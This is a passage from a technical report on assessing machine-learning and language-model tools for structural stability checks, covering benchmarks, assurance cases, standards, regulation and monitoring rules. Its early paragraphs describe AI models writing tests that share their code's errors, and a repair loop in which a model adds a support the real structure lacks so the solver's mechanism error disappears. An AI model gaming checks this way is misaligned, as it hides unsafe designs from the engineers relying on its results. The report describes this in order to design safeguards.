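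The fixed checks in these systems test for duplicate joints, members with no joint at one end, and joints that no member uses. They test only whether the model is consistent with itself, so they can miss an invented support. The benchmarks do not measure how often an invented support would hide a mechanism, because all the building frames have fixed bases and appear to be stable. The 2026 plane-frame system also cannot model diagonal bracing, which often keeps a frame from being a mechanism.

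Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced no correct structural model of any of the ten building frames when they had to write the whole input file in one attempt. The file format caused much of the trouble, since the analysis program SAP2000 could open only 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. These scores are weak evidence of how well models perform when they can run their code and correct it.

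A file that opens and runs may still describe the wrong structure. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu et al., 2026) tested nine AI models on 50 standard analysis tasks, three times each. With only general instructions, they produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but it matched the reference structure in 25.0%, and they completed the whole task in 22.0%. With specialised instructions and tools, 82.9% of runs succeeded, and GLM-5.2 reached 97.3%. Across all nine models, 67.3% of tasks succeeded in all three runs. Reconstructing a structure from an image remained one of the main obstacles. *OpenSeesAgentBench*, another benchmark, also warns against judging such systems mainly by whether their code runs.

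Letting a model test its own work helps, but the tests can repeat its mistakes. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 finite element programming tasks. The best model wrote correct code in 87.1% of single attempts. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but that figure is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know which attempt is correct. Its chance of succeeding in all three was 77.1%.

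Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 runs in which a model finished but submitted wrong code. In 73.1% of them, its tests covered too few cases. In 70.3%, it relied on general consistency checks, which an analysis of the wrong frame can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. These figures show that two checks by one model can fail together, but they do not give the chance that a test misses an error, because they cover only failed runs. When the researchers gave the coding and testing to separate agents, the chance of three successes rose to 88.8%, the highest in the study. They describe this part as exploratory.

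Some newer systems, including two mentioned in *Vibe Building* (2026), send the solver's results back to the language model and let it repair the design. This can mislead a stability check, because a mechanism makes the solver stop with an error, and adding a support is an easy way to remove that error. If the model adds a support that the real structure lacks, the solver may run without error, but it will have analyzed a different structure.

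*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) places checks at three points. The first tests the solver on ten standard problems, using reference values from an independent program where no formula exists. The second looks for misreadings before each analysis, such as taking the length of one span for the total length. The third compares the results with the design code. An office could add a rule that the language model may not change any bar, joint or support without pointing to it in the drawing. If the solver finds a mechanism, the system should report the motion to the engineer and leave the frame unchanged. StructureClaw already has a comparable safeguard. When it cannot repair missing or invalid information, it prompts the user or stops without running the analysis.

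## Writing the case for use and keeping it valid

After testing a classifier, an office has to decide whether to use it, and a client, insurer or court may later ask for the reasons. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a defined use. Engineers often call it a safety case when the main concern is harm to people. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require such cases.

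### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

The claim is about a particular version of the classifier in a particular use, and it needs to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, such as "Version 3 passes at most 0.5% of the mechanisms that our engineers have missed." A claim like "The classifier is reliable" is too vague to test.

Suppose the evidence for this claim is that the classifier detected all 598 mechanisms in a test, each from a past project in which the engineers had missed the mechanism and a later reviewer found it. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument would be that the office's engineers will keep missing the same kinds of mechanism, so the test result estimates the classifier's error rate in use.

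A doubt is a reason why the claim may be false even though the evidence is genuine. In this example, the collection contains only mechanisms that people eventually found. The ones they missed may also be harder for the classifier to detect. The office could reduce this doubt by running an exact calculation on a random sample of old designs that passed every review.

Paterson and colleagues draw their cases as diagrams in which a claim branches into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. Assumptions and the context of use have their own boxes. Dong and colleagues use a similar scheme, starting with a safety target for the whole system and dividing it among the components. Writing the assumptions separately also helps after approval, because the office can watch for changes that would make one false.

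An author who wants approval will naturally look for evidence in favour, so somebody else should write the list of doubts.

### The drawing classifier in two roles

The table gives a short case for the network of Zhang and colleagues in each of two roles.

| | Teaching aid | Sole check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Students who use the network do not learn false rules from it | The network passes at most 0.05% of the office's unstable designs as stable |
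| Argument | Students see the exact answer after each of the network's answers, so its errors do not go uncorrected | The test structures resemble the office's designs, and the network made few enough errors on them |
| Evidence | 93.7% accuracy on images of ten new structures, and an exact result for every frame in the exercise | 93.7% accuracy on images of ten new structures |
| Main doubt | Students may remember the network's answer better than the correction | The office's designs have supports, and the test structures had none |
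| Verdict | Acceptable, if the exact answer always follows | Not acceptable |

If a student tries 20 new drawings, the network will misclassify one or two of them on average. This is harmless, and possibly instructive, if the student first predicts the answer and then compares the network's answer with the rank test. It would be harmful if the network were the only source of feedback, because a beginner cannot tell which answers are wrong. The lecturer should also explain that the labels refer to free-standing structures and that crossing bars count as rigidly connected. The network adds little to such a lesson except a demonstration of how a classifier can fail, since the rank test also shows how the frame moves.

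The case for using the network as the only stability check fails regardless of the test statistics, because Zhang and colleagues left out supports. Even for an office that designed only free-standing frames, a test with five unstable structures would be far too small.

Dong and colleagues suggest requiring instead that a system with machine learning be at least as safe as the system or person it replaces. The network also fails this requirement as the sole check in an office whose engineers already analyse every frame by computer.

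| Evidence | Needed for the teaching aid | Needed for the sole check | What the published study supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Small plane frames in the study's drawing style | Every type of structure, support and drawing that the office submits | Plane bar structures without supports, in one drawing style |
| False-stable rate | A rough figure, so the lecturer can warn students | At most 0.05%, for example from 5,990 mechanisms without an error | A total error of 6.3%, not divided by class |
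| Boundary pairs | A few, which also make good exercises | Hundreds, from unrelated frames | None |
| Comparison with people | None | The office's present check on the same structures | An assumed score of 100% for experts |
| Effect on users | A short quiz with and without the network | Whether engineers stop analysing frames that the network passes | None |
| Monitoring | A way for students to report odd answers | Records, retests and rules for withdrawal | None |

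Some of the missing evidence would take little work to obtain. Zhang and colleagues published their dataset and source code, so a lecturer could retrain the network, draw some new frames and count the errors for each structure and class. That would probably be enough to support using the network as a teaching aid. To support using a network as the sole check, a developer would need a new dataset that includes supports, a new network and thousands of independent mechanisms.

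### AMLAS, a method from York

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case while a model is being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) contains the first version, and Paterson and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account in 2025. The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and fit it into a standard pattern of argument.

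The 2025 article's main example is a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The developers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. They then work out what the detector must achieve, based on the number of signs on the road and the number of camera frames that show each one. It must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

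An office can use similar reasoning to derive the false-stable rate it can tolerate, but it can't reuse the 95% figure. A car that misses a sign in one frame gets another chance a fraction of a second later, whereas the office has only one drawing, and the network's answers on rotated copies of it would not be independent.

For training and testing, the example combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold can rarely represent safety and that the developers must show that meeting this one satisfies all three requirements. A stability classifier makes only two kinds of error, so its developers can set a separate limit for each.

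The car must also reach its score in all the listed conditions of rain, fog, glare, daylight, dirt and damage to the sign, which together make 1,728 combinations. For drawings, the list would include line width, hinge symbol, scan quality, angle and size. The developers have to justify the list as well as the results, because they test only the conditions on it.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed, so it suits the network of Zhang and colleagues well in that respect. They mention convolutional networks for classification as a typical case. But they wrote it for autonomous systems, and it takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. A structural office has to supply these from its own knowledge of designs, reviews and building sites.

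### International standards and their status

The main international document on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which is still current. Technical reports like this one offer guidance but impose no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

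TR 5469 concerns electrical and electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that stops a machine. A building frame is not such a system, so the report does not strictly apply to a stability classifier, but its scheme for grading how AI is used is still helpful. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing it. Within level B, the grade depends on whether the tool can make decisions automatically. A classifier that approves designs by itself would resemble B1, the more demanding grade, and one that only advises an engineer would resemble B2.

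The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. A classifier of plane frames is easier to test than most deep learning models because the rank test can label the test cases.

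TR 5469 states that better accuracy is "not generally enough" to ensure safety. It lists four questions about test data, which apply to structural drawings as follows:

- Does the test include every dangerous situation that the hazard analysis identified, such as a missing diagonal or an overlooked hinge?
- Does it cover the reasonable variations of each situation?
- Are there enough cases, and are they diverse enough?
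- Do the answers stay the same under changes that a person would consider irrelevant?

For the drawing classifier, the answer to the last question is no, as its inconsistent answers on the new structures showed.

A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is in preparation. According to BSI, its scope includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, which is closer to the work of a design office. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1, on requirements, as a project in its catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, on examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. An office should not yet accept a supplier's statement that a tool "complies with TS 22440".

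Other industries have their own documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles (ISO, 2024), which builds on that industry's existing safety standards. Structural engineering has no equivalent with numerical limits. *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (2025) proposes a framework that includes robust validation, human oversight and attention to models that become less accurate over time. It uses eight fictional cases to develop these ideas, so it is more useful for finding questions than for setting a pass mark. For test methods, engineers can draw on the studies of steel channels and concrete walls by Esteghamati and colleagues, described earlier.

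### What professional bodies ask of engineers

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that a senior engineer review any design that an AI tool produces. It asks firms to make sure their engineers understand how a tool produces its results, and to keep such tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process. The Institution notes that the law in many places requires "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks whether a firm that uses AI for design meets this requirement.

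In *Calculation models*, a separate guide to language models, the Institution of Structural Engineers goes further and says that firms cannot currently rely on these models as independent checkers. A chartered or licensed engineer must check the work and accept responsibility for it. For the most independent checks on UK road structures, the checker should also avoid any tool built on the same underlying model as the designer's, because both tools may miss the same errors.

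Part of this guidance is becoming outdated. It quotes ChatGPT's June 2025 answer that it was unreliable at calculation, but by October 2026 the best model in the truss study by Apostolakis and colleagues solved 97% of the problems. The advice on independence does not depend on such scores and applies equally to two stability classifiers trained on the same drawings.

In July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, issued *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues. It divides uses of AI into three tiers of risk. Tidying text is low-risk and needs only a basic review. Preliminary analysis is medium-risk, and a competent engineer should compare the results with known data, calculations or standards. Uses that influence design decisions, safety-critical parts or formal sign-off are high-risk and need formal verification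 and validation, a clear trail back to the source data and assumptions, and independent review.

Verification here means checking that an output is correct, and validation means checking that it suits its purpose. A network could correctly label a free-standing triangle "stable" and pass verification, but the answer would fail validation if the engineer needed to know about the triangle on its supports. Cortis and colleagues also write that an engineer's responsibility for approving work is personal and "cannot be delegated to tools or systems". An engineer who signs a design that the classifier wrongly passed therefore remains responsible for the error.

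The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published a binding standard on surveyors' use of AI in September 2025, and it took effect on 9 March 2026. According to *RICS sets the standard* (McArdle and Benz, 2025), firms must keep registers of the AI systems that materially affect their services and of the risks. They must also question suppliers in writing, tell clients in writing when they will use AI, and record any concerns about the reliability of its outputs. The standard binds only RICS members and the firms that RICS regulates, but other structural engineers can use it as a model. McArdle and Benz expect that negligence claims could increasingly depend on whether a firm complied.

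None of these bodies gives a tolerable error rate or a test size, so an office has to supply the numbers itself.

| Body | Check that it asks for | Number left to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Institution of Structural Engineers | Review by a senior engineer | The share of errors that the reviewer may miss |
| Engineers Europe | Formal verification, validation and independent review for high-risk uses | The tolerable error rate and the number of test cases |
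| RICS | "Dip sampling", or spot checks, of outputs produced in large volumes | The size of the sample |

Whether a check works can depend on the missing numbers. In the earlier example of an office with 1,000 designs a year, the classifier labelled about 920 as "stable", and about one in 730 of those answers was wrong. A spot check of 50 such answers would have only a 7% chance of including a wrong one, so the office could do this check every year and never find a missed mechanism.

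### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A classifier that checks structural designs in an office is probably not high-risk, but the European Commission's guidelines on which systems qualify are still in draft.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The law firm William Fry notes that the Act does not extend those laws to products outside their scope. Drawing-checking software in a design office is not normally part of such a product, but software built into regulated equipment could be.

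A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that one listed use is as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. According to another firm, Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines limit this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and exclude functions that only provide information. A system that monitors a bridge and closes it to traffic would fit this description better than one that checks the bridge's drawings before construction.

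Calling a tool "advisory" may not exempt it from high-risk duties. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that, under the 2026 amendments, products whose AI functions only assist users do not automatically face these duties, provided that a failure would not create risks to health or safety. If a tool is the only check on a structure's stability, a false "stable" result could create such risks.

The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists education, and gives the scoring of exams as an example of a high-risk use. A network that students use for practice would probably not be high-risk, but one that marked their exams could be, even though its answers wouldn't affect the safety of any building.

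The Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to help developers comply had appeared, and it covers quality management. Building law and professional liability already apply, whatever the classifier's category.

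### Changes that require a new test

An assurance case applies to one version of the classifier in one role. The office should therefore record with every answer which trained model, cut-off and image-processing program produced it. The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends version control for datasets, so that a firm can return to an earlier version if bad data get in. Keeping the same records for models lets the office trace the designs that a faulty version passed. If version 3 turns out to miss a certain hinge symbol, the office can recheck only the 600 designs that version 3 handled.

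| Change | What may go wrong | What to do before further use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the network | Any answer may change, including correct ones | Repeat the whole test, with new structures if the developer has seen the old errors |
| The office changes the cut-off for "stable" | One error rate falls and the other rises | Measure both rates on structures that played no part in choosing the cut-off |
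| New drawing software changes the line widths or hinge symbols | The network misreads familiar structures | Redraw the test structures in the new style and test again |
| The office takes on a new type of structure | The network still answers "stable" or "unstable" | Check these designs by exact calculation until a separate test is complete |
| Engineers begin to skip their own analysis | A second check becomes the sole check | Recalculate the tolerable error rate and rewrite the case |

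After repairing a model, an office should retest it on other kinds of structure as well as the kind that prompted the repair. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect a model's protection against others. It also warns that a model which keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. An office should therefore use a fixed version and replace it only after a new test.

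TR 5469 also advises developers to plan for drift, a gradual change that makes a model less accurate. The Institution gives the example of a tool that designs to the first generation of Eurocodes, which engineers may have to withdraw when the second generation comes into effect. A new edition does not affect a stability classifier in this way, because the hinged square is a mechanism under any edition. The correct labels stay the same unless the office changes its labelling rules. The drawings and the mix of structures do change, and the office can track this by recording each month how many drawings fall outside the operating domain and which types of structure are new.

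### Why a clean record proves little

The office should record each time an engineer overrules the classifier, and use an exact calculation to determine which was right. The number of overrulings alone is a poor measure of accuracy. If the classifier raises 62 false alarms and the engineers respond by adding an unnecessary bar each time, the record will show no overrulings despite the 62 errors.

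Missed mechanisms are harder to record, because an answer of "stable" gives nobody a reason to look again. The error can stay hidden if a site crew adds a brace without telling the designers, a wall panel stiffens a frame that is a mechanism on paper, or the client cancels the project. The Institution of Structural Engineers asks firms to have a way to report concerns, possibly anonymously, and a way to trace projects in which a related error may have gone unnoticed. These measures will bring in more reports, but some missed mechanisms will still go unrecorded.

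Even complete records accumulate slowly. A classifier used as the second check in the earlier example receives two mechanisms a year, or ten in five years. If its false-stable rate is 6.3%, more than twelve times the limit for that role, it still has a 52% chance of detecting all ten. If people discover and report only a quarter of the mechanisms it misses, the chance of an empty failure log rises to 85%. With the same reporting rate, even a classifier that missed every mechanism would have a 5.6% chance of an empty log, so an empty log can't rule out any error rate at 95% confidence.

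The classifier processed 5,000 designs in those five years, but nearly all of them were stable and could not have revealed a false-stable error.

An office can get better evidence by hiding mechanisms in its normal work. Somebody who does not use the classifier takes ordinary designs, makes each one unstable with a small change, confirms this by exact calculation, and adds ten a month to the work. If the classifier detects all 120 in a year, the upper limit on its false-stable rate for such mechanisms is 2.5%. At this pace, reaching the 0.5% limit for a second check takes five years, so the office still needs the large test before it starts. The hidden cases also test the scanning, the software and the engineers' response to the answer. Each needs a secure mark in the office's records so that nobody can send it to a building site.

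### When to withdraw the classifier

The office should write its rules for withdrawing the classifier before putting it into use, when nobody yet depends on it. The table gives the chance of different numbers of misses among 120 hidden mechanisms, if the misses are independent.

| Misses among 120 | False-stable rate 0.5% | False-stable rate 1% | False-stable rate 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 45% | 70% | Over 99% |
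| At least two | 12% | 34% | Over 99% |
| At least three | 2% | 12% | 98% |

Three misses would be strong evidence that the classifier exceeds its limit of 0.5%. Waiting for three would be unwise, because a classifier with twice the permitted error rate would usually produce fewer. A reasonable rule is to suspend the classifier after any confirmed miss, find out which designs could contain the same fault, and recheck them. A classifier exactly at its limit would then be suspended in nearly half of all years, which is tolerable if engineers can analyse the frames themselves in the meantime.

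The office can also suspend the classifier without statistical evidence if an assumption in the assurance case proves false, the version changes without a retest, or a gap in the records would prevent the office from tracing affected designs. It should also withdraw the classifier if so many drawings fall outside the classifier's operating domain that engineers have begun to submit them anyway.

Suspending the classifier works only if another check can replace it the same day. The plan has to name the engineers and software for that check, and the office should practise the switch while the classifier is still in use. Engineers who have relied on the classifier for several years may need that practice most. After withdrawing the classifier, the office keeps the model, its test results and its outputs for as long as it keeps the design records, because somebody may discover a mechanism it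 missed long afterwards.
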